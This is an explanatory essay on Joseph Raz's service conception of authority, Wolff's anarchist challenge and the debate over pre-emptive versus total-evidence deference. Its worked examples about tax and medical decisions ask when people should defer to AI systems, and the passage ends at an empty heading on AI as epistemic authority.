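# The Service Conception of Authority and Deference to AI as a Better Judge

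## Why obeying another's judgement needs a justification

The service conception of authority is a theory in moral, legal and political philosophy about when one party has the right to tell another what to do. It holds that authority is legitimate only when it serves the people under it by helping them act on reasons they already have. The legal philosopher Joseph Raz developed it from the 1970s on and restated it in *The Problem of Authority* (2006). *The Service Conception* (Kirby 2017) calls it the most prominent and influential theory of legitimate authority, and even its opponents tend to start from it.

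Raz wrote about governments, courts, army officers and arbitrators. AI systems now raise his question too, because they match or beat skilled people at a growing range of tasks, and a great many people already ask them whether to accept a treatment, sign a contract or leave a job. If better judgement can give one person authority over another, then an AI system with better judgement seems to be a candidate for authority as well. If it isn't, authority requires more than good judgement, and it would be useful to know what else it requires.

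### How a say-so could create a duty

A driver plans to go straight on at a junction, but a man in the road tells her to turn left. If he is a passer-by, she can ask him why, and drive straight on if his answer doesn't convince her. If he is a police officer directing traffic, most people would say she now has a duty to turn left, even if he doesn't explain why. Even if the roads are the same in both cases, the officer's instruction gives her a duty she didn't have before, because of who he is.

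The officer has given her a different kind of reason, not just a very strong one. *The Point of Exclusionary Reasons* (Heuer, 2023) explains why strength can't be what distinguishes obligations from other reasons. That someone would enjoy a thing is a reason to do it, but nobody has an obligation to do what they would enjoy. Yet some obligations are trivial too. Breaking a small promise may hardly matter, but it still breaks an obligation.

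Philosophers call the officer's standing practical authority, which is the standing to give someone a duty to act by telling them to. Theoretical authority is expertise, which gives others reason to believe what the expert says but doesn't give the expert power to impose duties. Craig (2009), in *Raz and His Critics*, borrows the political theorist R. B. Friedman's terms for this distinction: the officer is "in authority", while a scientist is "an authority". One person can be both, like a legislator whose committee work has made her an expert on the budget. But a person can also have either kind of authority without the other. The officer may know less about the local roads than the driver does, and even the best cardiologist has no standing to order a stranger to stop smoking.

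Someone could also say "turn left" to the driver as advice or as a threat, and the words would affect her situation differently in each case. In an example of advice from *Requiem for a Concept* (Moore 2023), a forecaster tells someone that it will rain, so today is a bad day for a picnic. The reasons for and against picnics stay the same, since fresh air is still good and getting wet is still bad. Only the listener's beliefs about whether anyone will get wet should change.

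A threat adds a reason to act, which is the harm that will follow a refusal, but it creates no duty and leaves the person free to weigh that harm against everything else. Owens, in *What Is the Problem with Authority?*, treats a bank robber's order as a request backed by a threat. The robber wants the cashier to have a decisive reason to hand over the money and feels no need to pretend that he has a right to it.

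Someone who issues a directive wants more than either the forecaster or the robber does. A directive is an instruction meant to settle what the other person is to do. In Owens's example, an officer orders a soldier to confiscate a car and intends the order itself to put the soldier under an obligation. The soldier is not supposed to consider the motorist's inconvenience or the ill feeling it will cause between the army and the town. Those are real reasons against taking the car, but weighing them was the officer's job. There are limits, though, and if the motorist will die without the car, the soldier has to take that into account.

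A patient may still have a duty to follow her doctor's advice, for example because she promised her insurer that she would. But Owens notes that this duty comes from the promise, not from the doctor declaring it. Unless they are both in the army, the doctor cannot order the patient to follow the advice.

### Wolff's argument that no authority is legitimate

In *In Defense of Anarchism*, the American political philosopher Robert Paul Wolff (1970) attacks the idea that anyone has practical authority. He begins by separating authority from power. A man who hands his wallet to an armed thief recognises that the thief has power over him. When he pays his taxes, even though he thinks he could get away with not paying, he recognises that the government has a right to the money. We say that people who dodge their taxes "cheat" the government, but we wouldn't say that someone who hid money from a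 thief had cheated him.

This shows only that people believe in a right to rule. Philosophers call authority that people accept de facto authority, and they call the right itself de jure or legitimate authority. Whole populations could be wrong about who has that right. The right also does not follow from the fact that obedience often turns out well. Wolff grants that there are frequently good reasons to comply even with a very unjust government, since defiance may do more harm than submission. Craig quotes a related point from the philosopher A. John Simmons, who argues that showing an institution does more good than harm may justify having it, but showing that it is legitimate requires finding a special moral relationship between the particular people who give the orders and the particular people who are supposed to obey.

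Wolff thinks no such relationship is possible between a state and an adult who takes moral responsibility seriously.

1. People who can choose freely and can reason about their choices have an obligation to take responsibility for what they do.
2. Taking responsibility means working out for oneself what one ought to do, and making the final decision oneself. Wolff calls this autonomy.
3. Authority is a right to be obeyed, and to obey is to do what someone says *because* they say it.
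4. So a person who accepts another's authority lets that other make the final decision, and fails in the obligation to be autonomous.
5. If the obligation to be autonomous always holds, nobody can have a duty to obey, and no authority is legitimate.

The argument depends mostly on the second premise, which Wolff means strictly. The autonomous person may take advice, but only after determining that it is good. He may learn about his obligations from others as mathematicians learn from one another, by following a proof and seeing that it works, but not as one learns from an explorer, by believing reports of places one has never seen. He may also do exactly what he is told without obeying. On a sinking ship where everyone else is obeying the captain, he will probably man the lifeboats as the captain says, because people would die in the confusion if he didn't, but he would do the same if everyone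 were following a passenger's instructions instead. The only political arrangement that meets Wolff's standard is a direct democracy in which every law needs a unanimous vote, since each citizen then obeys only what he has himself willed.

Wolff makes a concession that weakens his argument more than he admits. He says that when he puts himself in a doctor's hands, he commits himself to whatever treatment the doctor prescribes, and so gives up his autonomy in matters of health. He thinks this is reasonable, and even wonders whether, in a world of technical expertise, it is ever reasonable *not* to give up one's autonomy. But if giving it up is sometimes reasonable, then the obligation to be autonomous sometimes gives way, and the fifth step requires that it never does. Elsewhere Wolff softens the obligation to one of achieving as much autonomy as possible, and accepts that even this is demanding.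 On his view, American citizens ought to learn enough science to reach their own conclusions about nuclear policy. This is at least consistent, but it makes the obligation look much less like something everybody already accepts.

Raz disputes the second premise. In Raz's view, a person who follows an authority still relies on their own judgement, because that judgement led them to recognise the authority, just as it leads them to keep promises or take advice. Gur (2024), in *The Razian Response to Philosophical Anarchism*, observes that Raz does not dispute the moral importance Wolff gives to autonomy, only its supposed conflict with authority. Gur also thinks that some of the conflict survives, because even if Raz is right, one part of a person's autonomy gives way to another. This seems correct, since a driver who uses her judgement to conclude that traffic officers are worth obeying then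 stops using it to decide what to do at the junction.

Owens thinks obedience has a further drawback that Raz leaves out, though he doesn't dispute Raz's answer to why one should let somebody else decide. When a soldier confiscates a car under a binding order, responsibility for the act passes to the officer, and the soldier can send anyone who complains to his superior. If liberty includes the ability to answer for what one does, then someone who obeys loses some liberty, however wise the order was.

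So if Raz's reply works, it shows that legitimate authority is possible, but not that any particular ruler, court or expert has it. Gur distinguishes Wolff's a priori anarchism, which holds that the notion of justified authority is unsound, from a posteriori anarchism, which holds only that the justifications offered so far have failed. Raz rejects the first and accepts a moderate version of the second, since he doubts that people have a general obligation to obey the law. On his account, authority must be justified case by case, over particular people and on particular matters.

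### Reasons about reasons

How can it ever be rational to do what one is told when the reasons one can see point the other way? Raz's answer depends on a distinction he set out in *Practical Reason and Norms* (1999; first published in 1975) and illustrated with the example of a father called Colin.

Colin has promised his wife that in every decision about their son's education he will act only for the boy's interests. He now has to decide whether to send his son to a public school. If he does, he won't be able to resign from his job and write the book he badly wants to write. The benefits to his son and the loss of the book are first-order reasons, which count directly for or against doing something. The promise is a reason for Colin not to *act on* his wish to write the book when he makes this decision. It doesn't make the book less worth writing or add to the advantages of the school. A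 reason to act, or not to act, for some other reason is a second-order reason. Raz calls the negative kind an exclusionary reason.

Suppose the book matters so much that, if every reason counted, Colin ought to keep his son out of the school. Raz's surprising claim is that Colin should still send him if the boy's interests favour it, because the promise excludes the book from consideration, even though it is the stronger reason. The promise doesn't exclude anything that bears on the boy's interests, much as the soldier's order excludes the motorist's inconvenience but not the danger to his life.

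Raz uses the same structure to explain orders and rules. A binding directive gives its subject a first-order reason to do as directed, together with an exclusionary reason not to act on certain reasons against doing it. Colin gave himself both kinds of reason by promising, and an authority gives them to someone else by issuing a directive. Not everyone accepts that exclusionary reasons exist, and Moore titled his essay a requiem for the idea. But the idea captures the sense that someone under a duty is no longer supposed to weigh the reasons for and against acting, which talk of strong reasons misses.

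### The arbitrator

Raz's model for authority is a dispute that two people refer to an arbitrator. The Philosophical Disquisitions blog post *Raz and Argument from Authority* (2013) gives the example of two neighbours. One works late and needs quiet in the evenings, while the other, Paul, wants loud music to unwind after a hard day. The dispute turns unpleasant, and they agree to let a third party decide.

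Suppose the arbitrator rules that the music must stop at nine. She should have reached that ruling by weighing the neighbours' reasons, the need for quiet and the need to unwind. Once she has given it, it replaces those reasons. A terrible day doesn't entitle Paul to turn the volume back up at a quarter past nine, because she has already allowed for his terrible days. The ruling may bind him even if it is a poor one. If it bound the neighbours only when it was right, they would have to settle the quarrel themselves to know whether to obey, and they went to an arbitrator because they couldn't do that.

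For the same reason, the two sides must be able to tell what the arbitrator's ruling is without reopening the argument. Philosophical Disquisitions gives the example of two farmers who disagree about how to divide their land. Telling them to divide it fairly doesn't help, because they disagree about what is fair. They can follow a ruling that puts the line "exactly midway between the boundary fences".

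Raz gives the neighbours' advance agreement to accept the ruling only a small part in explaining why it binds them. As Kirby explains, Raz thinks that consent can tip the balance in marginal cases but generally cannot legitimate an authority that fails to help its subjects act on their reasons. It is disputed whether this view can account for arbitrators at all. In *Authority, Arbitration and the Claims of the Law*, Vinx (2007) argues that Raz's main test of legitimacy, which requires that subjects do better by following the authority than by not following it, cannot explain how the law could claim the kind of authority an arbitrator has.

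### Conforming and complying

At nine o'clock Paul switches the music off because the arbitrator said so. He may not care about his neighbour's work, and may think the ruling absurd. In Raz's terms, he has *conformed* to the reason his neighbour's work gave him, because he did what that reason favoured, but he has not *complied* with it, which would mean understanding the reason and acting because of it.

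Under the service conception, an authority must improve people's conformity with reasons, which means getting them to do what those reasons support. Kirby points out that the conception could hardly require compliance, which means acting for those reasons, because the whole purpose of an exclusionary reason is to stop people acting on the first-order reasons for themselves. This modest standard is a merit for many purposes, since a patient who takes the right dose gets well whether or not she understands the pharmacology.

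Raz's account can also look too modest, because fear of punishment and skilful manipulation both produce conformity, yet neither seems to give the person who uses it any right to be obeyed. Kirby suggests a reading of Raz that avoids this result, on which authority is a device that people use, on their own judgement, intending to act better than they otherwise would. They conform to the first-order reasons by complying with the second-order ones that the authority supplies. A robber whose threats happened to steer his victim towards the right choice would improve her conformity with reason but have no authority over her, because she was not using him as a guide.

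## The conditions Raz sets for legitimate authority

Raz published his test for legitimate authority in his 1985 article "Authority and Justification" and included it in his book *The Morality of Freedom* the following year. When he returned to the account in 2006, he acknowledged that many readers had found it implausible and that it might look too thin because it relies on so few ideas. He revised parts of it and defended the rest.

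The main idea is the normal justification thesis. In the 1986 wording, which Quigley (2023), in *Against Deference to Authority*, quotes in full, the normal way to establish that someone has authority over a subject is to show that the subject will probably comply better with the reasons that apply to him if he accepts that person's directives as binding and tries to follow them, than if he tries "to follow the reasons that apply to him directly". (Raz wrote "comply" in 1986 and "conform" in 2006. Conformity is what he needs, for the reasons given above.)

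Neither the directives themselves nor the penalties for disobeying them count among those reasons. If directives counted, any ruler could pass the test just by issuing orders, since people who obeyed an order would conform better to the reason it created than people who ignored it.

With the word "normal", Raz allowed that authority might occasionally exist without passing this test, and that something else might defeat the claim of a person who passes it. For example, the claim could be defeated because some decisions are people's own to make, even if they make them badly. Raz accepted this in 1986, but in 2006 he made it a separate requirement, the independence condition, under which the matter must be one where conforming to reason is more important than deciding for oneself.

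The dependence thesis is about how an authority should use its position. Kirby quotes Raz's statement in *The Morality of Freedom* that all directives should rest on reasons that "already independently apply to the subjects" and that bear on what they do in the circumstances at hand. Kirby takes this to mean that the authority must itself try to weigh those reasons. The arbitrator in the noise dispute, for instance, shouldn't consider which neighbour is more likely to hire her again.

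The reasons that apply to a subject can go beyond her own interests. A taxpayer may have a moral reason to help support people who can't work. If a legislature bases a tax on that reason, the tax satisfies the dependence thesis even though it leaves the taxpayer poorer.

These claims form a short argument. People ought to do what the reasons that apply to them support, but they often do it badly when they work from the reasons directly. Suppose that somebody else weighs those same reasons, as the dependence thesis requires, that a subject would get closer to what the reasons support by following that person's directive, and that getting it right is what counts on this matter. Then the subject's own reasons favour following the directive. If she weighed them again, against the directive, she would be counting them twice. Raz therefore holds that an authority's decision is "meant to replace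 the reasons on which it depends" (quoted in Himma, *Just cause you're smarter than me*, 2007).

### What the thesis compares

The normal justification thesis compares two ways a particular person's life could go, one in which she tries to follow the authority and one in which she doesn't. It is easy to mistake for a claim about who knows best.

Raz's test depends on what happens when a person tries to follow the directives, including any misunderstandings and lapses, so even good directives can fail it. Suppose a physiotherapist prescribes exercises that would cure a patient's bad back if he did them properly, but he always does them wrong and would have recovered faster by resting. She fails the test for him, however much she knows about backs. An AI system has the same problem if its instructions are correct but its users regularly misapply them.

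Raz also changed what following the authority is compared with. In the 1986 version, the alternative was that the subject would try to act on the reasons directly. In the 2006 version, it was that he would not intend to be guided by the authority. This change can affect whether an authority meets the condition. For example, a man could follow a medical app that judges symptoms better than he does, but worse than his sister, a doctor whom he would otherwise ask. Read literally, the 1986 condition is met, because the app does better than his own weighing of the reasons. The 2006 condition is not, because without the app he would have followed his sister.

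The later version seems better. If authority is meant to help people act on their reasons, it would be odd to grant it to an adviser for improving on something the person was never going to do. But this version makes authority depend on what else is available. The same app might pass the test for a man who has no doctor in the family and can't afford to see one.

### Safe medicines

Raz's example is the law on the safety of pharmaceutical products. People have reasons not to take harmful medicines or give them to their children, whether or not there is any law on the subject. Most people can't tell by looking at a pill whether it is safe. If someone would avoid harmful medicines more reliably by following the drug-safety laws than without their guidance, then the normal justification thesis is met, and the law can have authority over her on this matter.

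The law loses that authority if it serves the drug companies instead. A patient has no reason of her own to protect a manufacturer's profits, so if officials write the rules for that purpose, and following them no longer protects her better than the alternative, she has no reason to treat them as binding.

In an intermediate case, officials might write the rules to please the companies and still produce something safer than guesswork, perhaps because the companies don't want to harm their customers. Patients would then do better by following the rules, so the rules meet the normal justification thesis. But they violate the dependence thesis, because the officials based them on reasons that aren't the patients'. Kirby counts the dependence thesis as a necessary condition of legitimacy, so on his reading these rules would have no authority. If the thesis is instead read as a standard for how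 authorities ought to behave, the officials are doing their job badly but the rules may still bind. This second reading fits Raz's "should" more naturally, but it has the uncomfortable implication that a body could keep its authority while serving somebody else, as long as its subjects had nothing better to follow.

An authority can pass the test by having better knowledge, but Raz also mentions steadier judgement. Someone in severe pain may know how many tablets are safe and still take too many, and a rule limiting how much a pharmacist can sell her may keep her closer to what she has reason to do. An authority can also relieve people of the burden of inquiry. A patient with some scientific training could perhaps read the trials for every medicine she takes and reach sound conclusions, but this would cause her a good deal of worry and take weeks of work when she has other things to do.

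The remaining way is coordination, where an authority gets people to act together for a result none of them could reach alone. For example, antibiotics stay effective only if patients in general follow the same restrictions, however sparing any one patient is. Quigley argues that coordination by itself couldn't establish authority on Raz's view, because a tyranny can coordinate people very effectively through fear.

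An AI system could plainly offer knowledge, steadiness and saved time. It could coordinate people only if enough of them were already following it.

### Authority in pieces

In *The Morality of Freedom*, Raz argues that a law can have authority over most people but not everyone. His example is a pharmacologist, who may know more about the risks of a drug than the officials who regulate it. Quigley describes a pharmacologist with a rare illness who is deciding whether to take an illegal drug for it. On Raz's account, she can reasonably consider the question for herself, because she wouldn't do better by deferring to the law. She still has to defer on building regulations, since she knows no more about them than anyone else. Raz also gives the example of a villager who has lived beside a river all his life and may not be subject to the government's authority over how to navigate and conserve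 it.

Authority therefore exists piecemeal, between a particular body and a particular person, over particular matters. On Raz's account, states routinely claim more authority than they have, because they claim the same power over everybody and the law contains no exception for people who are well informed.

Some rules about drugs still bind the pharmacologist, despite her expertise. Quigley notes that reasons of coordination seem to apply to everyone equally. The pharmacologist's knowledge of antibiotics gives her no reason to ignore a scheme for preserving them, since the scheme depends on how many people join in, regardless of how much they know.

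If authority can vary from one domain to another, it matters how broadly each domain is defined. Suppose workers avoid far more injuries by following a safety body than they otherwise would, but its instructions for safety at home are worse than people's own habits. If home and work are treated as one domain, people who always follow the body may still suffer fewer injuries overall than people who never do. It would be absurd to conclude from this that the body has authority over safety at home.

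Raz avoids this conclusion with what can be called the smallest-class rule. A body has authority over a domain only if it meets the conditions for the domain as a whole and there is no part of the domain for which people can know that it fails to meet those conditions. So the safety body keeps its authority over workplaces but has none over homes.

The words "can know" are essential because they mean that authority is defeated only by failures that people can identify in advance, such as those in all the instructions about homes. Every authority makes mistakes, and one could always describe a part of its domain made up of exactly those mistakes. If that were enough to defeat authority, no mistaken directive would ever bind anyone. But Raz holds, in a line that Quigley quotes, that legitimate authorities make mistakes and that "in such cases we should conform with the directive".

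### An AI system with a known weakness

These conditions are not limited to governments. *The Death of the Legal Author* (2026), a paper on generative AI and law, interprets Raz as meaning to describe one basic structure that all kinds of authority share, including a parent's, an expert's and a government's. Whether an AI system could have practical authority is a separate question, but the smallest-class rule matters even if the system can only give advice.

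Suppose a shopkeeper makes a hundred tax decisions each year and can ask an AI system about any of them. Ninety concern domestic tax, where the system is right 95 per cent of the time and she would be right 70 per cent. The other ten concern a flat she lets out abroad. The system is known to be poor at foreign tax and gets only 40 per cent of these right, while she has filled in that country's forms for years and would again get 70 per cent right.

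She can expect to get 70 decisions right if she makes them all herself, and 89.5 if she follows the system on everything (85.5 on domestic tax and 4 on the flat). So the system passes the normal justification thesis for tax as a whole. But she can expect to get 92.5 right if she follows it on domestic tax and makes her own decisions about the flat (85.5 plus 7). Under the smallest-class rule, the system could therefore have authority over her domestic tax at most.

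An average score for a whole field, like an injury rate for homes and workplaces combined, hides differences between the parts. It may show that following the system on every question is better than never following it, but people can usually choose to follow it on only some questions.

The shopkeeper should make an exception for the flat because she is better at foreign tax than the system is, not merely because the system is bad at it. Her neighbour has also bought a flat abroad, but he has never seen the forms and would get 30 per cent right. If he has nobody else to ask, he does better by following the system on foreign tax too. A published list of a system's weaknesses is therefore not enough to determine where every user should stop following it.

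Now suppose the system's errors are just as common, but nobody can tell beforehand which answers will be wrong. The shopkeeper knows that around ten of the hundred answers will be wrong, but following all hundred is still the best she can do.

Some weaknesses fall between these cases because people can recognise them only roughly. When the shopkeeper decides a foreign question herself, her chance of getting it right rises by 30 percentage points. When she mistakes a domestic question for a foreign one and decides it herself, her chance falls by 25 points. If she decides all ten foreign questions herself but also more than twelve of the domestic ones, she does worse than if she had followed the system on everything. Someone who has heard that a system is unreliable "on complicated cases", and who thinks most of her own cases are complicated, could easily lose more than she gains by overriding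 it.

Quigley thinks that making exceptions by subject doesn't go far enough, because people with no expertise can sometimes see that an authority is wrong in a single case. He calls this accidental expertise. In his example, a government facing a pandemic has sensibly divided the country into districts and banned travel between them. A woman lives at the edge of one district, and someone she loves lives a few streets away in the next, seriously ill with something else and unable to get proper care. She isn't an expert on pandemics and doesn't object to the policy, but she knows about the sick person, and no official had that in mind when drawing the boundary.

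Most people would say that she should go. But the case falls within a domain where the government is the better judge, and she couldn't have listed the exception in advance. She can discover it only by considering whether this law is worth obeying on this occasion, which a binding directive was supposed to spare her. Quigley concludes that Raz should give up exclusionary reasons and settle for a habit of obeying the law. People would follow the habit without much thought until a warning sign prompted them to deliberate.

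The objection is strong against law and somewhat weaker against an AI system. Quigley traces the problem to laws having to be general, since a legislature can't provide for every exceptional case, such as a sick relative near a boundary. An AI system can answer one person about one case, so if the shopkeeper knows something unusual about a transaction, she can type it in and ask again. But she still has to realise that the fact matters, and people often know things about their own situation that they wouldn't think to mention.

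### Self-reliance and what is left of Wolff's argument

Raz replied to Wolff that people who follow an authority remain self-reliant, because they used their own judgement in deciding to follow it. In the 2006 article he compares following an authority to using technical devices. A sailor in fog who steers by her compass, against her own sense of direction, is still thinking for herself. She has judged that the compass is more reliable than she is, and she is using it to get where she wanted to go. Raz thinks the capacity for rational action also has a goal, which is to act as reason requires, and that people can reach it indirectly by following someone else.

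Raz had put the point more strongly in his 1979 paper "Legitimate Authority", where he claimed that reason never justifies people in abandoning their right and duty to act on their own judgement of what they ought to do, all things considered. This sounds much like Wolff, but the things a person considers can include second-order reasons. If the sailor judges that she has good reason not to act on her own sense of direction, then following the compass *is* acting on her judgement, all things considered. Kirby finds the principle curious because Raz never defended it and doesn't seem to have stated it again.

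If Raz is right, the fourth step of Wolff's argument fails, because someone can accept an authority without giving up the final decision about what she ought to do. Wolff could insist that autonomy requires working through the first-order reasons every time, but his concession about doctors makes that hard to maintain.

But as Kirby points out, this reply works only if the subject's own judgement selected the authority, and the normal justification thesis doesn't guarantee that. Someone might do better by trying to follow a government even if she has never considered the question or firmly believes the opposite. In 2006 Raz added that an authority's legitimacy must be knowable to its subjects, and Kirby thinks the passage can be read as requiring them to believe in it. Elsewhere, writing about what governments owe to citizens with false beliefs about the good life, Raz seems to require no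 such belief. Kirby argues that Raz must choose between these positions. If authority requires the subject's belief, it is compatible with her self-reliance, but a government can't have authority over citizens who wrongly reject it. If it doesn't, the government can have authority over those citizens, but their own judgement didn't select it.

Raz's argument fits someone who checks an AI system's record, decides that it judges better than she does, and follows it, but not a patient whose hospital uses such a system to set doses, even if her doses are now right more often. At most, she judged that the hospital was worth trusting. Whether she remains self-reliant depends on how much that judgement was about the system.

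Even if Raz's reply succeeds, much of Wolff's case against the state stands, since piecemeal authority is much less than states claim. Leipold (2016), in *Political Anarchism and Raz's Theory of Authority*, argues that political anarchists can also challenge Raz's reply. Philosophical anarchists like Wolff deny that the state has authority, while political anarchists claim that people would be better off without states. If the political anarchists are right, a state might help its subjects act on their reasons better than they could alone and still do worse than the arrangement that would replace it. No citizen can switch to that arrangement by herself, so the normal justification thesis may still favour obedience for each of them.

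## Whether a better judge's verdict replaces one's own reasons

Someone who accepts that an authority judges better than she does must still decide what to do with her own opinion. Under Raz's pre-emption thesis, a directive replaces the reasons that the authority was supposed to take into account, as the arbitrator's ruling replaced the neighbours'. The subject should not weigh the directive together with those reasons. As McMyler (2014) explains in *Epistemic Authority, Pre-emption, and Normative Power*, Raz lets her think about the displaced reasons as much as she likes, as long as she doesn't act on them.

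On the rival total-evidence view, a better judge's verdict is evidence, perhaps very strong evidence, and the person who receives it should weigh it with everything else she knows. Lackey (2018) defends this view in *Experts and Peer Disagreement* and compares that person to a juror. Jurors hear expert witnesses for both sides. Nobody tells them that an expert's word settles the matter, and they would have very little to decide if it did.

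### The argument from track records

Raz's main argument for pre-emption is about people who weigh an authority's verdict alongside their own reasons instead of letting it replace them. Suppose someone knows that an authority makes fewer mistakes than she does. She makes up her own mind first and then, where they disagree, adds some weight to the authority's side. When the added weight changes her answer, she errs only as often as the authority, but when it doesn't, she errs as often as before. Raz concludes that she can match the authority's accuracy only by following it every time.

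Suppose a family doctor has to decide which moles need a specialist's attention, and half of them do. An AI system that examines photographs is right 90 per cent of the time, and she is right 70 per cent. Their errors are independent, so she is no more likely to be wrong about the moles the system gets wrong than about the others. Out of 100 moles, their average results will be as follows:

| | Doctor right | Doctor wrong |
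|---|---|---|
| **System right** | 63 | 27 |
| **System wrong** | 7 | 3 |

The system is right in 27 of the 34 cases where they disagree, or about 79 per cent. If she always follows it, she gets 90 right. If she tosses a coin whenever they disagree, she gets the 63 that both get right plus, on average, half of the 34 disputed cases, which makes 80. Deferring in a further tenth of the disputes adds two correct answers on average, so she does best by deferring in all of them.

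The philosopher Linda Zagzebski makes the same point using experiments on guessing, which Lackey describes. A light flashes green 75 per cent of the time and red otherwise, and the subject has to predict the next flash. Rats always choose green, so they are right 75 per cent of the time. People try to match the pattern by choosing green about 75 per cent of the time, so they are right only 62.5 per cent of the time. A doctor who occasionally overrules a good system just because it is bound to be wrong sometimes makes the same mistake.

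All this assumes that she can't tell in which seven disputes she would be right. Raz makes the assumption explicit when he supposes that there is "no other relevant information available". Quigley finds this an odd starting point, because other information is usually what makes people want to disagree. Suppose the doctor has known some of her patients for years and can tell whether a mole has changed, which a single photograph can't show. She is right about these patients 97 per cent of the time, and the system is still right 90 per cent of the time. They will disagree about 12 or 13 of every 100 such moles, and the system will be right in only about 22 per cent of those disputes, so she should overrule it.

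Raz can accept this, because under his smallest-class rule the system would lack authority over the doctor's long-standing patients. He is still right that she shouldn't split the difference between the system's verdict and her own, even though his critics are right that she shouldn't follow the system in every case.

As with the shopkeeper's foreign tax questions, she has to pick her exceptions well. When she overrules the system, she gets 7 more answers right per 100 patients she does know well, but 20 fewer per 100 patients about whom her judgment is no better than usual. The policy increases her correct answers only if she does know more than 74 per cent of the patients in this group well.

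Lackey proposes policies such as following an authority except when one is certain that it is wrong, and claims that they would do better than always following. This is true for people who are usually right when they are certain. Hexsel answers in *Epistemic Authorities, Preemption and Predatory Behavior* that laypeople are often certain of things that are false, perhaps because they know so little about the subject.

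Lackey has a better objection. Even if the doctor ought to follow the system every time, its verdict may always *outweigh* her reasons and never replace them. She would give the same answers either way. With ordinary patients, weighing the two opinions properly does always favour the system, because its odds of being right are nine to one and hers are seven to three.

But by weighing, she also learns how confident to be. When she and the system agree, they are right about 95 per cent of the time, and when they disagree, the system is right about 79 per cent of the time. If its verdict replaced her reasons, she would be 90 per cent confident in both cases.

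Suppose a further test is worth ordering whenever the chance of error is above 15 per cent. A doctor who lets the system's verdict replace her own reasons never orders it. A doctor who weighs the two opinions orders it for the 34 patients about whom she and the system disagree, who include 7 of the 10 that the system gets wrong. Her opinion is very useful for deciding when to check, even though it is no use for overruling the system about these patients.

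### From action to belief

Raz's thesis was about what to do, while the doctor is deciding what to believe. Zagzebski extended the thesis to belief in *Epistemic Authority* (2012), whose title is the usual term in this literature for theoretical authority. McMyler quotes her as saying that the fact that an authority believes something is a reason to believe it, and that this reason replaces one's other reasons. In her version of the normal justification thesis, another person's belief has authority for me if I conscientiously judge that I am more likely to reach the truth by believing what that person believes than by working it out myself. In a second version, I judge that I am more likely to reach a belief that will survive my careful reflection. Raz agreed that experts can have this kind of authority, and thought that people benefit from expert advice only if they let it pre-empt their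 own assessment of the evidence.

Lackey objects that Zagzebski's conditions are too easy to meet. Someone raised among white supremacists may conscientiously judge that their teachings will survive her reflection, because they also taught her the beliefs she reflects with.

McMyler doubts that the extension makes sense. Exclusionary reasons, like Colin's promise, are reasons not to *act* on other reasons, whereas a reason for belief has to bear on whether something is true. A change in a mole bears on whether the mole is dangerous, but whether the doctor should use that fact is a question about the doctor, and the answer isn't evidence about the mole. McMyler tentatively concludes that if pre-emptive reasons are second-order reasons, as Raz thought, there can't be pre-emptive reasons for belief.

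Two defenders of pre-emption avoid this difficulty by using the more familiar idea of undercutting defeat. Grundmann, in *Preemptive Authority*, gives the example of Fred, who sees some widgets that look red. A colleague then tells him that a red light is shining on them. She hasn't given him any evidence that the widgets are some other colour, but he can no longer use their appearance as evidence that they are red. Constantin and Grundmann, in *Epistemic Authority*, argue that an authority's belief undercuts a layperson's evidence in the same way, because it gives her reason to think that somebody better at evaluating that evidence has already done so.

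As Hexsel sets out their argument, a layperson who still gives her own evidence some weight will be a little more or a little less confident than the expert. But she has reason to think the expert's degree of confidence is more accurate than hers, so keeping her own would be irrational. Hexsel uses this against Lackey's point about outweighing. Someone who gives her own evidence any weight may reach the expert's answer, but he doesn't see how she could reach exactly the expert's degree of confidence.

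The argument is good if the AI system has evaluated the doctor's evidence. If it had taken in everything behind her opinion and judged it better than she did, she would learn nothing from disagreeing with it, and she should be 90 per cent confident in its verdict whether they agreed or not. In the mole example their errors were independent, so she did learn something from disagreeing. Feldbacher-Escamilla and Schurz, in *Yet Another Argument Against Preemption*, also conclude that pre-emption is false once one adds reasonable assumptions about reliability to the formal framework that Grundmann and his colleague use.

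### What people could lose by setting their reasons aside

As Hexsel presents it, Constantin and Grundmann's thesis has two limits. An expert's verdict displaces only evidence of the kind the expert specialises in, and it doesn't displace evidence that the layperson has reason to think the expert ignored. So the doctor may use what she knows about a changed mole. The second limit answers the objection that experts don't consider everything, but to apply it she must first go through her own reasons to see whether the expert might have missed one.

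The exception applies widely when people ask an AI system about their own lives, because they often leave out relevant facts. A patient can presume that a chatbot has taken the pharmacology into account, but not her limp, unless she mentioned it.

The second limit, to the expert's own subject, helps with advice that seems absurd. In Zagzebski's example, a physician tells a patient to take 4,000 pills an hour for the rest of her life. Zagzebski says the patient may trust her own belief that this is wrong more than she trusts the physician, and Lackey replies that this is still weighing one against the other. Grundmann's better answer is that the patient can still use reasons from outside medicine. Four thousand pills an hour is more than one a second, and she can see without medical training that nobody could keep that up day and night.

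Grundmann also warns that expert claims can seem absurd and still be true. If someone added 12 metres to a rope that fits tightly round the equator, the rope would hang about 1.9 metres above the ground all the way round, though most people guess that it would still lie almost on the ground.

Experts can also exploit the trust people place in them. Lackey raises this problem in *Preemption and the Problem of the Predatory Expert* (2021). One of her cases, which Hexsel describes, is an American gynaecologist who sexually assaulted thousands of patients over 30 years. Suppose such a doctor tells a worried patient that what he is about to do is standard procedure. If his word on gynaecology replaces her own reasons, it seems she ought to believe him.

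Hexsel replies that pre-emption applies only to what the expert actually believes, and that this man is lying. If the assault began before he reassured her, she already has plenty of reason to doubt his sincerity. The reply is weaker if he reassures her first and the only sign of wrongdoing is that the examination seems to have no medical purpose. That is a judgement about gynaecology, which Constantin and Grundmann would have her set aside. The total-evidence view is better guidance here because it lets her give some weight to her sense that something is wrong, even though he knows far more medicine than she does.

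People may also lose good reasons they already had, as Christoph Jäger objects in *Epistemic Authority, Preemptive Reasons, and Understanding* (2016). Someone might reach the right answer for good reasons and then learn that an expert agrees. Pre-emption seems to require her to stop relying on those reasons and believe the answer on the expert's word, which looks worse than believing it for her own reasons.

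According to Lackey, Zagzebski holds that the displaced reasons stay in the person's mind and are only unavailable for weighing. Presumably the person could use them again if she stopped trusting the expert. But Lackey points out that a person who has deferred for years may never have collected any reasons to go back to.

The philosopher Arnon Keren defends pre-emption differently, by explaining trust itself in terms of pre-emptive reasons. If he is right, a patient who weighs everything her doctor says against her own reading doesn't really trust him, and the total-evidence view leaves little room for trust as people ordinarily understand it. This is a good reason to think that pre-emption is a real part of how people deal with experts. But the gynaecologist's patients trusted him, and Keren's account doesn't help anyone decide whom to trust.

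### Whether AI systems can be authorities on what is true

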